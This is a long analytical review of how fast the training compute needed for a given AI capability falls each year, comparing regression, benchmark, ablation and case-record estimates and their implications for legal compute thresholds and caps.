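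The trend is based on AlexNet and the five later models that each set a new record for efficiency. The 44-fold gain is a ratio of two amounts of training compute, so it has no statistical interval, but it depends heavily on details of the method. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, and stopping it there would have reduced the gain to 30-fold. When Hernandez and Brown smoothed the schedule that controls how strongly each training step adjusts the parameters, the measured efficiency of newer models often rose by two to four times. The gain also varies by task, and in machine translation they found a 61-fold reduction in training compute over three years.

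The result also depends on the target accuracy. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that early models can reach an easy target with a little more compute, which makes better training methods look unimportant. If the target is hard, early models might need an enormous amount of compute to reach it, and better methods then seem to explain almost all of the improvement.

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) fitted the scaling law with its time terms, which avoided the need for a single target. They collected data on more than 400 language models from about 200 papers and their own tests, and 231 of these models, from 2012 to 2023, had all the information they needed. The losses came from three standard test texts, two of them taken from Wikipedia. They tried about 90 versions of the formula and compared them by leaving out one model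 at a time and predicting its loss from the rest.

In their preferred version, the required training compute halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is equivalent to a 2.7-fold fall each year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. Later writers usually round the figure to 3, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still gives a range of 2 to 6 times a year, based on a 2024 study.

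The fitted constants are about 0.06 for p and 0.9 for q, so after a year one parameter counted for 1.06 old ones and one token for about 2.5. Multiplying these gives the yearly fall in training compute of about 2.6 times. Neither rate is statistically distinguishable from zero on its own, because whenever the regression raises one it lowers the other. Only their sum is stable, so the estimate is poor evidence on whether developers learned to make better use of parameters or of data.

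The interval is less certain than the central estimate. When Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues pooled their ten best versions of the formula, the halving time hardly changed, at 7.8 months, but its interval widened to between 1.5 and 17.6 months. A halving time of 1.5 months would mean a 256-fold fall each year. Epoch AI reports a later recalculation with updated data that gives a 3-fold yearly fall, with an interval from 1.5-fold to 64-fold. The trend also looks odd over long periods, because it implies a total reduction of about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023, while nothing in the dataset directly shows a reduction of even 10,000-fold.

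A more basic problem is that the regression assumes all developers have equally good recipes in any given year. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) reports that developers differ by a factor of up to 61 in the compute they need to reach the same capability. It also reports that improvements shared across the industry reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 7.5 over the whole period it covers.

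Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows how such differences bias the estimate. Developers decide how much data to use after seeing how good their recipe is. If those with better recipes also use more data, the regression attributes some of the recipe's effect to the data and understates progress. If they use less data because a better recipe lets them compete with less, the regression overstates progress. In simulations with true progress of 45% a year, a correlation of 0.5 between recipe quality and data produced an estimate of 16.5%, and a correlation of −0.5 produced 93%.

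Whitfill also gives a rough indication of how large the error might be. The regression obtains q by dividing the yearly improvement by β, the exponent that measures how much extra data helps. Experiments that hold the recipe fixed put β at about 0.37, but the regression put it at 0.04. If the experimental value is right, the regression overstates the growth rate about ninefold, and the compute needed would halve roughly every six years instead of every 8.4 months. That estimate is probably too pessimistic. Whitfill calls the comparison a first pass, and the two values of β could differ for other reasons, such as the small size of most models in the dataset. But Anson Ho, who co-led the 2024 paper, has called the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

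### Estimates from benchmarks

Loss on Wikipedia text is also an imperfect measure of what a regulator cares about. It hardly reflects post-training, which can make a model much better at mathematics or programming without making it better at predicting ordinary text. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks, are a better measure, but within a year or two the best models answer nearly everything correctly and the scores no longer distinguish between them.

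Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by putting 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. They assumed that a model's score follows an S-shaped curve:

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ is the logistic function, which runs from 0 to 100%. A model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals the model's capability. Because different models were tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks, 1,324 scores were enough to place old and new models on the same scale. GPT-4's estimated capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65.

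They then related capability to training compute, F:

capability = k × ln F + b

The slope k is how much capability extra compute buys, and b is the quality of the recipe. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of

g = e^(Δb / k).

Measuring k separately from b requires models of different sizes that share a recipe. Enough data was available for three families from Meta (Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1), with four models in each, and these gave an average k of 0.168. Among the most capable models, excluding distilled ones, b rose by 0.297 a year. The estimated yearly fall in training compute is therefore a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

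This method separates recipe from scale more cleanly than the 2024 regression, but its estimate depends heavily on twelve models. Because k is the divisor in an exponent, a small change in k changes the estimate a lot. Using Llama 2 alone gives a fourfold yearly fall (interval 1 to 10), while using Llama 3.1 alone gives a 20-fold fall (interval 7 to 50). Ho, Denain and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to exclude it. When they followed the models with the best recipes instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate rose to a ninefold yearly fall.

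They also checked the result by direct observation. They took a narrow band of capability, found the first model in it with known training compute, and picked out later models that reached the band with less compute than any earlier one. A line through these models gives the yearly fall in compute without any assumption about k. Across ten bands, the estimated fall ranged from 2 to 400 times a year, with a median of about 10. A simple regression of capability on compute and time gave 20 times a year.

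The direct method can give badly wrong estimates when two models are released close together. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. This mostly shows that two companies used very different amounts of compute to train similar models at about the same time. Treating the difference as a trend would imply that the compute needed falls by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, each year.

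Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute nevertheless preferred the direct method, because it needs few assumptions and uses more models. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) combined Epoch AI's compute estimates for models from 2023 to 2025 with an index that averages ten benchmarks. At every fifth point on the index, Scher fitted a line through the models that had reached that score with less compute than any earlier model. The median slope of these lines is a 16-fold fall in compute per year. A weighted average, using weights Scher chose by judgement, is a 57-fold fall, which the title rounds to 60.

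Much of the difference between the median of 16 and the weighted average of 57 comes from one level of the index. At a score of 45, the fitted fall is almost 30,000 times a year, and without that level the weighted average would be about 25. The fitted line at that level starts with Grok 3, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched about a week later with far less estimated compute. A commenter suspected that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, both widely seen as wasteful, accounted for the whole result. Scher reran the analysis without them and got a weighted average of 44 and the same median of 16, and the commenter withdrew the objection. The median is still the better summary, since one outlying level cannot change it much.

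A comparison of two models from the Chinese company Alibaba gives some support to estimates of a rapid fall. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute, which implies a fall of roughly 40-fold a year. But the newer model reasons at length before it answers and is more expensive to run. Scher's overall estimate is 20-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 200.

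In 2026 Anson Ho reviewed this literature for Epoch AI in *The least understood driver of AI progress* and put the yearly fall at a factor of about 10 for all training, including post-training, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. This is a judgement that Ho says might change from one day to the next. It is based partly on estimates from different methods, which all show a fall of at least several times a year, and partly on cases such as OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. That model used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on a broad test of knowledge, which implies a fall by a factor of 2 to 5 a year. Post-training improvements add to that, but there is too little public data to express them as a yearly rate.

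### Why the figures differ

| Estimate | Models | What stays fixed | Yearly fall | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | AlexNet's accuracy | 1.7 times | None given |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Language models, 2012–2023 | Loss | 2.7 times | 1.8 to 6.3 (95%) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Language models to 2025 | Benchmark capability | 6 times | 1 to 50 across families |
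| Scher | Language models, 2023–2025 | Benchmark index | 16 (median) or 57 (weighted average) | Own view 20, from 2 to 200 (80%) |
| Anson Ho | Review of earlier estimates | Capability, all training | 10 times | 2 to 50 (80%) |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues held loss fixed, so their estimate covers only pretraining, whereas benchmark scores also rise with post-training and with data chosen to suit the test. Developers may train specifically for popular benchmarks, which would make progress look faster than it is. Ho, Denain and colleagues tested for this by comparing benchmarks that leading developers report with ones they do not. Models looked slightly more capable on the reported benchmarks, but the difference was not statistically significant.

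The estimates also cover different groups of models. Some measure how much the leading developers' training methods improve, which matters for forecasts of the frontier. Scher measured catch-up, the time until someone repeats an existing result with less compute. Catch-up can be faster because followers know that the result is possible, may have read how to get it, and can train on the leader's outputs. The first model may also have used compute inefficiently, in which case the early savings reflect that inefficiency more than general progress.

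Distillation can greatly reduce training compute. DistilBERT, an early example that Ho cites, kept 97% of its parent model's capabilities with about 3% of the parent's training compute. But when Ho, Denain and colleagues put distilled models back into their data, their estimate went from 6 times a year to 5, which suggests that distillation does not explain the high estimates. However, developers often do not disclose distillation, so the group treated as undistilled probably contained some distilled models already.

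Selecting the model trained with the least compute at each level biases the estimated yearly fall upward. Outsiders have to estimate the training compute of many models, and a model whose compute they underestimate is especially likely to look like a new record. An early version of Scher's analysis put the fall at about 200 times a year because of a few such errors, which Scher then corrected.

For a compute threshold, catch-up is the more relevant measure, since the models that escape the threshold will mostly come from developers catching up with the leaders. The estimate should also include distillation, because the European guidelines do not count the parent model's training compute towards the smaller model's total. The catch-up figures are too high for this purpose, partly because they mostly leave out post-training compute, which the thresholds count. Scher thinks, however, that it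 was below 10% of pretraining compute for most of these models. An average of benchmark scores may also improve faster than the particular ability a law is meant to address. A figure of around 10 times a year is easier to defend than 3, which covers pretraining alone and stops in 2023, or 60, which depends heavily on one level of one index.

(Another figure of about 3 times a year measures something else. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites a fall of 3.22 times a year in the price of running open models at a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, after allowing for cheaper hardware. That concerns inference, and a model can become cheaper to run without becoming cheaper to train.)

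### How long a threshold lasts

Suppose that a capability needs 10^26 FLOP today, which is the American threshold, and that the requirement falls g times a year. After t years it needs 10^26 / g^t. It reaches 10^25 FLOP, the European threshold, after

t = ln 10 / ln g years.

| Yearly fall | Time from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP | Time from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
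| 6 times | 15 months | 2.6 years |
| 10 times | 1 year | 2 years |
| 16 times | 10 months | 20 months |
| 60 times | 7 months | 13.5 months |

The same times apply to any tenfold or hundredfold margin. A capability that needs 10^27 FLOP today would drop to the American threshold in 2.1 years at the slowest of these rates and seven months at the fastest. The published rates differ by a factor of 20, but the times differ by a factor of less than four because they depend on the logarithm of g. Anson Ho's interval of 2 to 50 times a year still gives a range of seven months to 3.3 years.

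A regulator would have to divide the threshold by g every year to keep covering the same capability. If a revision takes two years to pass, the new figure is already 9 times too high at g = 3, 100 times too high at g = 10 and 3,600 times too high at g = 60. The European Commission could perhaps keep up with the slowest rate, but a state legislature would struggle even with that.

The number of chips needed falls just as fast. The cluster of 16,384 chips that trained Llama 3.1 405B could complete 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP in about two months. If the requirement falls tenfold each year, the same result in the same time takes about 1,640 chips a year later and about 160 the year after that. This matters most for proposals to cap training compute worldwide, which rely on finding every large cluster. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) concludes from the published range, a yearly fall by a factor of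 3 to 60, that governments would probably also have to restrict some AI research to hold back AI progress for more than a few months.

### Causes, scale and changes in the rate

All these calculations treat g as a constant, but the regressions do not explain what produced it. They measure progress as a residual, the part of the improvement that extra compute does not account for. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* compares this to total factor productivity, the growth in output that economists cannot trace to more labour or capital. g therefore combines the effects of better architectures, cleaner data, distillation and training for the test.

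Anson Ho compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. If training efficiency improved tenfold each year, DeepSeek-V3's recipe should be about a million times more efficient, yet the two designs are not that different. Ho thinks much of the gain came from better data, including text written by other models. If so, a developer could not get that part of the gain just by copying a published architecture. The regressions also contain no information on who found each improvement, so they cannot be used to test the premise that AI systems speed up the search for improvements.

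The evidence also comes mostly from models far smaller than those the laws cover. In the 2024 dataset, about 80% of the models with known compute used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP, at least a thousand times less than the European threshold. Ho, Denain and colleagues included larger models, but too few to check whether the rate changes with size, so they assumed it does not. That assumption is doubtful, since *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces most of the measured gain to innovations that save more compute at larger scale.

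Attempts to detect a change in the rate over time have been inconclusive. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues tested for a change in the rate at the start of each year from 2016 to 2020 and found a pronounced speed-up only for 2017, but their test was too weak to detect small changes. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that the capability of the best models grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, at 0.69 units a year instead of 0.35. However, that growth includes the effect of larger training runs, and their method reported an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none. Their data and Scher's end in 2025, so neither analysis covers the models released in 2026.

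## Controlled experiments on the methods that save compute

A controlled experiment called an ablation can show which changes reduced the compute needed for training, which the regressions cannot. Researchers measure how much compute a recipe needs to reach the same loss with and without a single change. The ratio is the compute-equivalent gain. If the recipe needs 3 × 10^18 FLOP without the change and 10^18 with it, the gain is three.

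Among published models, good training recipes may come with more data or bigger budgets. In an ablation, the researchers decide which model gets the change, so they can keep those differences from affecting the comparison. The result shows what the change caused, but only for models of the size they trained.

The AI company Reflection describes current practice in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Before training Beam, which has 23.4 billion active parameters, its researchers tried every proposed change on a ladder of smaller models with roughly 0.3 to 6 billion. They fitted a curve to the losses of the unchanged recipe,

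L = a × C^b + c (with b negative),

and used it to work out how much compute that recipe would need to match the changed model. Dividing this by the compute the changed model had used gave the gain. They treated differences under 5% as noise and accepted a change only if it saved compute reliably across the ladder. Models with fewer than 0.5 billion active parameters gave them little signal. That is a reason for caution about the two studies that bear most directly on compute thresholds, because both used much smaller models.

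### Small savings in small models

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT, is the more thorough of the two. They looked for the methods behind the 22,000-fold fall in training compute that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They tested a transformer, the 2017 design behind most current language models, in which each token can draw directly on all the earlier ones. The model had 3.6 million parameters and trained on 20 tokens per parameter. This took about 1.6 × 10^15 FLOP, six billion times less than the European threshold.

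| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalising signals before each block of the network instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of the older optimiser SGD | Below 2 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal position encoding, which tells the model the order of the tokens | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU, the function that shapes each unit's output | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm instead of LayerNorm, a simpler form of normalisation | 1.09 |
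| Newer schedules for the learning rate | Below 1.05 |

Even these modest gains do not multiply. Gundlach and colleagues undid four of the improvements at once. If the separate gains were independent, training should have needed about 3.5 times as much compute, but it needed only 1.33 times as much. Removing one part from a training recipe that developers have tuned around it exaggerates how much that part contributed. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would probably run worse than it did in the Model T.

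They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, the leading design before 2017, which reads text one token at a time and carries a running memory. The full change from LSTM to modern transformer gave a 7.9-fold gain. Estimates from other papers add a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, 3 for better datasets and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 76, so the known methods fall short of 22,000 by a factor of 290.

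### Why the same method saves more in a large run

Gundlach and colleagues then trained both designs at a range of sizes, from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters for transformers and to 20.5 million for LSTMs. For each they fitted a curve to the loss above a floor of 1.9, which no model could get below:

- LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)
- Transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

The exponent sets how steeply the loss falls as compute grows. Setting the two losses equal and solving for the ratio of the two amounts of compute gives

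saving = (39.7 / 86.2)^(1/0.067) × C^(0.093/0.067 − 1),

where C is now the transformer's compute. If the exponents were equal, the power of C would be zero and the saving would be the same at every scale. Here the power is about 0.39, so the saving grows by a factor of 2.4 with every tenfold increase in compute.

| Transformer's compute (FLOP) | LSTM's compute for the same loss (FLOP) | Saving |
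|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 6 × 10^15 | 6 times |
| 10^17 | 4 × 10^18 | 37 times |
| 10^20 | 5 × 10^22 | 540 times |
| 10^22 | 3 × 10^25 | 3,200 times |

Only the top row lies within the range where they trained both designs. The others extend the curves.

The second method whose saving grows with scale is a newer rule for dividing compute between parameters and data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any extra compute into a larger model. DeepMind's Chinchilla study found in 2022 that the data should grow about as fast as the model. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the saving from the Chinchilla law rather than running the comparison. They found that the two rules do about equally well near 10^20 FLOP, but that the newer rule reduces the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they take as the typical frontier budget of 2023.

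At that budget, the move from LSTMs to transformers accounts for a factor of 352, the Chinchilla rule for 3.7, and everything else for 2.6, which multiply to about 3,360. The two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of this total on a logarithmic scale, which is used because the factors multiply. The 22,000 is 6.5 times this total, and better data or error in the extrapolation could explain the difference. For a model trained with 10^16 FLOP, the total gain may be only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware gain that Moore's law would bring over ten years.

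The figure of 3,360 is very uncertain. When Gundlach and colleagues held the curves fixed at 10^16 FLOP and made the gap between the exponents 25% smaller or larger, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. They also warn that few people have studied how to scale LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. Anson Ho of Epoch AI objects that the extrapolation covers five orders of magnitude and that the difference in slope may depend on scale. Earlier experiments gave conflicting results on whether the slopes differ at all. One on speech models found a steeper curve for transformers, while one on machine translation found little difference between designs.

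The finding also changes what a yearly rate of progress means. In a hypothetical series of transformers that share one recipe but are each trained with more compute than the last, efficiency rises by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against an earlier transformer recipe. In a regression that includes models from the LSTM era, one invention whose benefit grows with training compute can therefore look like a steady supply of new ones.

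### Sorting methods by how much they depend on compute

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) asked whether language models could keep improving if developers could not get more compute. They called a method compute-independent if it helps about equally at low and high compute, and compute-dependent if it helps little or does harm until training runs are large. Based on published results, they classed the transformer (a gain of 20 to 50) and mixture-of-experts designs (7 to 11) as compute-dependent.

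The experiments tested five other methods on two small copies of GPT-2, with about 50 million and about 110 million parameters. Each model trained for 50,000 steps. A method's gain is the number of steps the unmodified model took to reach a given loss, divided by the number the modified model took.

| Method | Group | Gain at 50 million | Gain at 110 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
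| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| These three together | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The last three single methods all modify attention, the step in which the model combines information from different tokens. With sparse attention, the model uses only some of the earlier tokens when it processes each new one. With multi-query attention, it stores less information about the earlier tokens. FlashAttention rearranges the calculation to suit the chip's memory. It cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320 with almost no change in the number of steps. This makes training cheaper but does not help a developer get under a threshold counted in FLOP.

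The results fit only loosely with the two groups of methods that Sanderson and colleagues take them to support. The combined gain of the "independent" methods fell by almost half when the model doubled in size, so those methods also seem to depend on scale, but in the opposite direction. The "dependent" methods became less harmful but never showed a gain. The larger model with sparse attention also reached a lower loss than the unmodified one (3.42 against 3.54), which by the paper's definition should have given a gain above one, but the reported gain was 0.96. Two model sizes this close together could hardly establish a trend.

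The experiment shows that some methods save compute even in very small runs, which people with few chips can do. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that models could improve without crossing the thresholds that trigger legal duties. They also expect automated search to work especially well for finding such methods, since each test takes little compute. The developers with the most chips could then run the most tests, so they might find even these compute-independent methods first.

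Both studies used short texts, which put some methods at a disadvantage. Gundlach and colleagues trained on sequences of 128 tokens, whereas current models handle hundreds of thousands. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, multi-query attention performed worse than the original design at any given length, but it was valuable because it made much longer texts practical. An ablation on short texts measures the loss in quality but not this benefit.

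### Larger and newer experiments

There is now much better evidence about how much compute mixture-of-experts designs save, which Gundlach and colleagues assumed was a flat factor of 2. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained more than 300 models of up to 28 billion parameters at the Chinese company Ant Group. They found that the saving over a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, grows with compute and exceeds a factor of 7 at 10^22 FLOP. They tested this prediction by training a mixture-of-experts model with 0.85 billion active parameters and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model reached a slightly lower loss with about a seventh of the compute.

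That run used about 5 × 10^21 FLOP, three million times as much as one of Gundlach's ablations, so it is far stronger evidence that savings can grow with scale. Replacing the factor of 2 with 7 would raise the total from 3,360 to nearly 12,000, although part of the improvement in these designs came after 2023.

Small tests can also miss a saving altogether, so a developer who relies on them may drop a useful method. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports on Canon layers, small additions to a transformer that pass information between neighbouring tokens. An earlier comparison on real text had found no benefit. The new one used at least ten times as many tokens and a better dataset, with models of up to 8 billion parameters, and the Canon models did better on all six measures in all four settings. This doesn't prove that the gain grows with scale, because a larger experiment is also more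 sensitive, and the researchers could not tell whether the extra tokens or the better data explained the improvement.

Neither Gundlach's team nor Sanderson's ran experiments on data, but Patel and Han (2026) did in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took one public model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models with the combinations, using up to 10^19 FLOP per run. They judged the models on ten fairly easy sets of test questions, because losses on different datasets are not comparable. In the largest runs, six years of better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and six years of better model recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7.

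Multiplying these gains gives 44, but the 2025 recipe on the 2025 data was only about 15 times as efficient as the 2019 pair, a gain of 1.57 times a year. The shortfall resembles the one Gundlach and colleagues found when they undid several changes at once. The yearly gain is also well below the threefold gain that Epoch AI estimates for pretraining. Patel and Han give several possible reasons, including that their runs were too small to show gains that depend on scale and that other kinds of data would do better on other tests. They also point out that many model improvements kept very large runs from breaking down rather than saving operations.

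Better data may save less compute at larger scales. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared raw web text with five filtered versions, using models of 15 million to 7 billion parameters. Raw text gave the worst results with little compute. But it beat all five filters once models had at least 330 million parameters and trained for long enough, probably because a large model can learn something from poor text without being harmed by it. For a full-size web collection of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues project that raw text would overtake a standard filter at about 10^30 FLOP. That is ten thousand times the American threshold, so filtering should still save compute for any developer near the current legal thresholds.

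### What this means for compute thresholds

If savings grow with scale, the largest developers gain most from each new method. On the LSTM and transformer curves, a developer that trains with 10^26 FLOP gets about six times the saving of one that trains with 10^24 FLOP. Developers whose runs stay small would gain less than the yearly averages suggest, because those averages come from models that grew while their training methods improved.

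Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* quantifies this using figures from the first version of Gundlach's paper, which had higher totals. Efficiency rose 21,400-fold for developers whose compute grew with the frontier, but only 155-fold at a constant 10^18 FLOP. At that constant scale, the compute needed for a given loss halves about every 13 months instead of every 7. Forethought infers that a hard cap on the size of training runs would work better than earlier estimates implied, because developers under the cap would never reach the scale where the largest savings appear.

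The same reasoning is less reassuring about the thresholds in force. A run of 10^24 FLOP counts as small under the law, but it is about 600 million times the size of Gundlach's ablations and large enough for most scale-dependent methods to save compute. If the fitted curves held that far, a result that takes an LSTM 10^25 FLOP, the European threshold, would take a transformer about 4 × 10^21. One such invention would cut the compute required more than two thousandfold. Later inventions of the same kind would save less, because the capability would already need only a much smaller run. Scale dependence therefore makes the fall in required compute more uneven, with large drops when a new design arrives and slower progress in between.

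Methods that need larger runs probably don't explain all recent progress. Anson Ho notes that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which better data would explain more easily. Data work is also easy to automate. Patel and Han cite a remark by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that many past improvements in datasets were of a kind that automated researchers could find simply by comparing datasets.

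At Patel and Han's rate, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 1.57 a year. A capability that now needs ten times a threshold's compute would then take about five years to come down to the threshold, compared with one year if the requirement falls tenfold annually. Five years is probably too long, because their experiment left out synthetic data, distillation and reinforcement learning. None of the other ablations measures how much compute distillation saves either.

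Forethought knows of no study that shows how the gain from reinforcement learning varies with compute. It expects the gain to grow with scale, because a model has to solve some problems by chance before training can reward it, and small models stop improving at a much lower level. An experiment would be hard to design, because reinforcement learning comes last and its results depend on every earlier choice of data and training. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models, which reinforcement learning made possible, was worth a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Those models cost much more to run, but the thresholds do not include that cost.

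## Case records of how compute-saving methods are found

Controlled experiments measure how much compute a method saves, but not how much compute was needed to find it. The amount needed to find new methods determines whether limits on compute could slow the search for them. The thresholds now in law hardly affect that search because they apply to finished models. A compute cap that also covered experiments would prevent the discovery of compute-saving methods if finding them takes a lot of compute.

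### What 36 innovations cost to develop

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Peter Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pretraining innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. An innovation qualified if the developers used it in these models or their predecessors, or cited it as the inspiration for a change. For each innovation, Barnett estimated the total compute used to train all the models for the paper that introduced it, including those for ablations. Barnett also estimated the hardware capacity, meaning the combined speed of the chips the researchers used.

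| Innovation | Year | Development compute (FLOP) | Hardware, in H100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10^19 | 0.08 |
| AdamW optimiser | 2017 | 1.8 × 10^19 | 0.3 |
| PTD-P, a way to divide training among many chips | 2021 | Negligible | 480 |
| Chinchilla scaling law | 2022 | 1.05 × 10^23 | Not reported |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2.5 |
| DeepSeekMoE, a mixture-of-experts design | 2024 | 1.2 × 10^23 | Not reported |
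| Multi-token prediction | 2024 | 3.9 × 10^23 | Not reported |

Nine of the 36 methods took a negligible number of operations to develop. Most of these reorganise a calculation without changing its result, so they can be tested in a few training steps, though some tests need hundreds of chips. Among the other 27, development compute grew by a factor of 2.53 a year (95% interval 1.86 to 3.38) and hardware capacity by a factor of 2.14 (1.44 to 2.76). Computing performance per dollar improved by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so researchers must also have been spending more.

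The absolute amounts of compute are still small. A cap at the compute used to train GPT-2, on the order of 10^21 FLOP, would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, as would a limit of eight H100 chips. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. The catalogue's figures for the published experiments behind all 36 innovations add up to about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a sixth of the European threshold for a single model.

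However, the share of one half covers a whole decade, and the recent innovations used more compute. Eight of the 36 date from 2024, and the least compute-intensive of those took 2.8 × 10^21 FLOP. A cap of 10^21 would have blocked all eight, at least as the researchers carried them out. If the trends continue, Barnett expects the median innovation in 2028 to need about 10^24 FLOP (leaving out the negligible cases) and about 1,000 H100 chips. A cap at that level might slow the search, though it would still be 10 to 100 times below what developers used to train frontier models in 2025. The result for eight chips is weaker, because the catalogue has hardware figures for only 23 innovations, none of them from 2024.

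A simple count also gives every innovation the same weight. Thirteen of the 36 perform mathematically equivalent operations more efficiently, which saves time, memory or money but does little to bring a model under a threshold counted in FLOP. Of the other 23, which matter most for such thresholds, only seven took less than 10^21 FLOP to develop. A strict cap would therefore have blocked about two thirds of them, compared with half of all 36.

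A cap again looks less effective if we weight the innovations by how much compute they save. The transformer accounts for most of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues could explain, and few of the innovations took less compute to develop. A single H100 running at 40% of its peak speed could perform all the operations in the original paper's experiments in about 28 hours. Their other scale-dependent innovation, the Chinchilla rule, took a hundred times more compute to develop than a cap of 10^21 operations would allow. Barnett did not estimate the savings from each method, so nobody knows which of these two cases is more typical.

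With 4 × 10^19 FLOP, the transformer's inventors could not have learned how much compute their design would save in a run hundreds of times larger. Other researchers often confirm such savings later, and the catalogue mostly leaves their work out. One exception is a technique that trains a model to fill in a missing passage. OpenAI's original experiments took 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP, and DeepSeek's validation took 8.6 × 10^22, so confirmation can take more compute than discovery. Under a strict cap on all training, though, developers would only need to know what works below the cap, because nobody could carry out larger runs.

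The catalogue also contains only successes. Researchers may have used far more compute on failed ideas and early trials, so Barnett treats the figures as a lower bound on the compute they used. The compute required could be lower than the figures, because people who are short of chips run smaller experiments and stop the unpromising ones sooner. These two errors work in opposite directions, and nobody has measured either.

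One of the caps Barnett considers gives each developer a compute allowance that resets, for example 10^21 FLOP a month. Under that limit, teams that spread their experiments over successive months could have completed 25 of the 36 innovations within a year each, but the Chinchilla experiments would have taken almost nine years. A tight cap would therefore delay discoveries that need a lot of compute much more than those that need little, and it would have to be thousands of times lower than the thresholds in force.

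### A public race to train one small model

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition run by the researcher Keller Jordan, shows step by step how a training recipe improves, which papers seldom do. Contestants train a small language model on eight H100 chips until its loss on FineWeb, a public collection of web text, falls to 3.28. The starting point is the smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. The fastest run wins, and contestants publish their code, so each record builds on the last.

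In May 2024 the run took 45 minutes. By March 2026, a series of 77 records set by 36 contributors had cut that to 86 seconds. Wang (2026) reported that in June an automated research system from the company Recursive cut the time from 79.7 seconds to 77.34. Training was then 35 times faster than in May 2024. If the chips ran at 40% of their peak speed, the June run would have used about 2.5 × 10^17 FLOP, roughly one forty-millionth of the European threshold.

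Most of the early gains came from applying methods that had already been published. Contestants added rotary position encoding, for example, and one cut training time by 30% by switching to a newly released library function for attention. The main exception was the third record, which introduced a new optimiser, Muon. Muon adjusts each update to a layer so that a few strong directions do not dominate it. Later records came more from changes to attention, the division of work between chips and low-level code.

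By March 2026, ideas that contestants took directly from papers or software libraries had made training 6.7 times faster. Ideas they adapted from elsewhere had made it another 3.0 times faster, and ideas they invented during the competition another 1.6 times. Invented ideas became more common as the obvious ideas to import ran out. Muon was the only invented idea among the first 20 records, but such ideas made up a third of the records after January 2025.

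A shorter training time does not always mean fewer operations. *measuring the dark energy of ai progress* compares the two, using training FLOP estimates that the AI systems Claude and Codex made from the record-holding code. Estimated FLOP fell roughly in proportion to time, so most of the speed-up seems to come from using less compute. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* estimates that machine-learning ideas saved about 19 seconds and engineering about 9 over one stretch of the competition.

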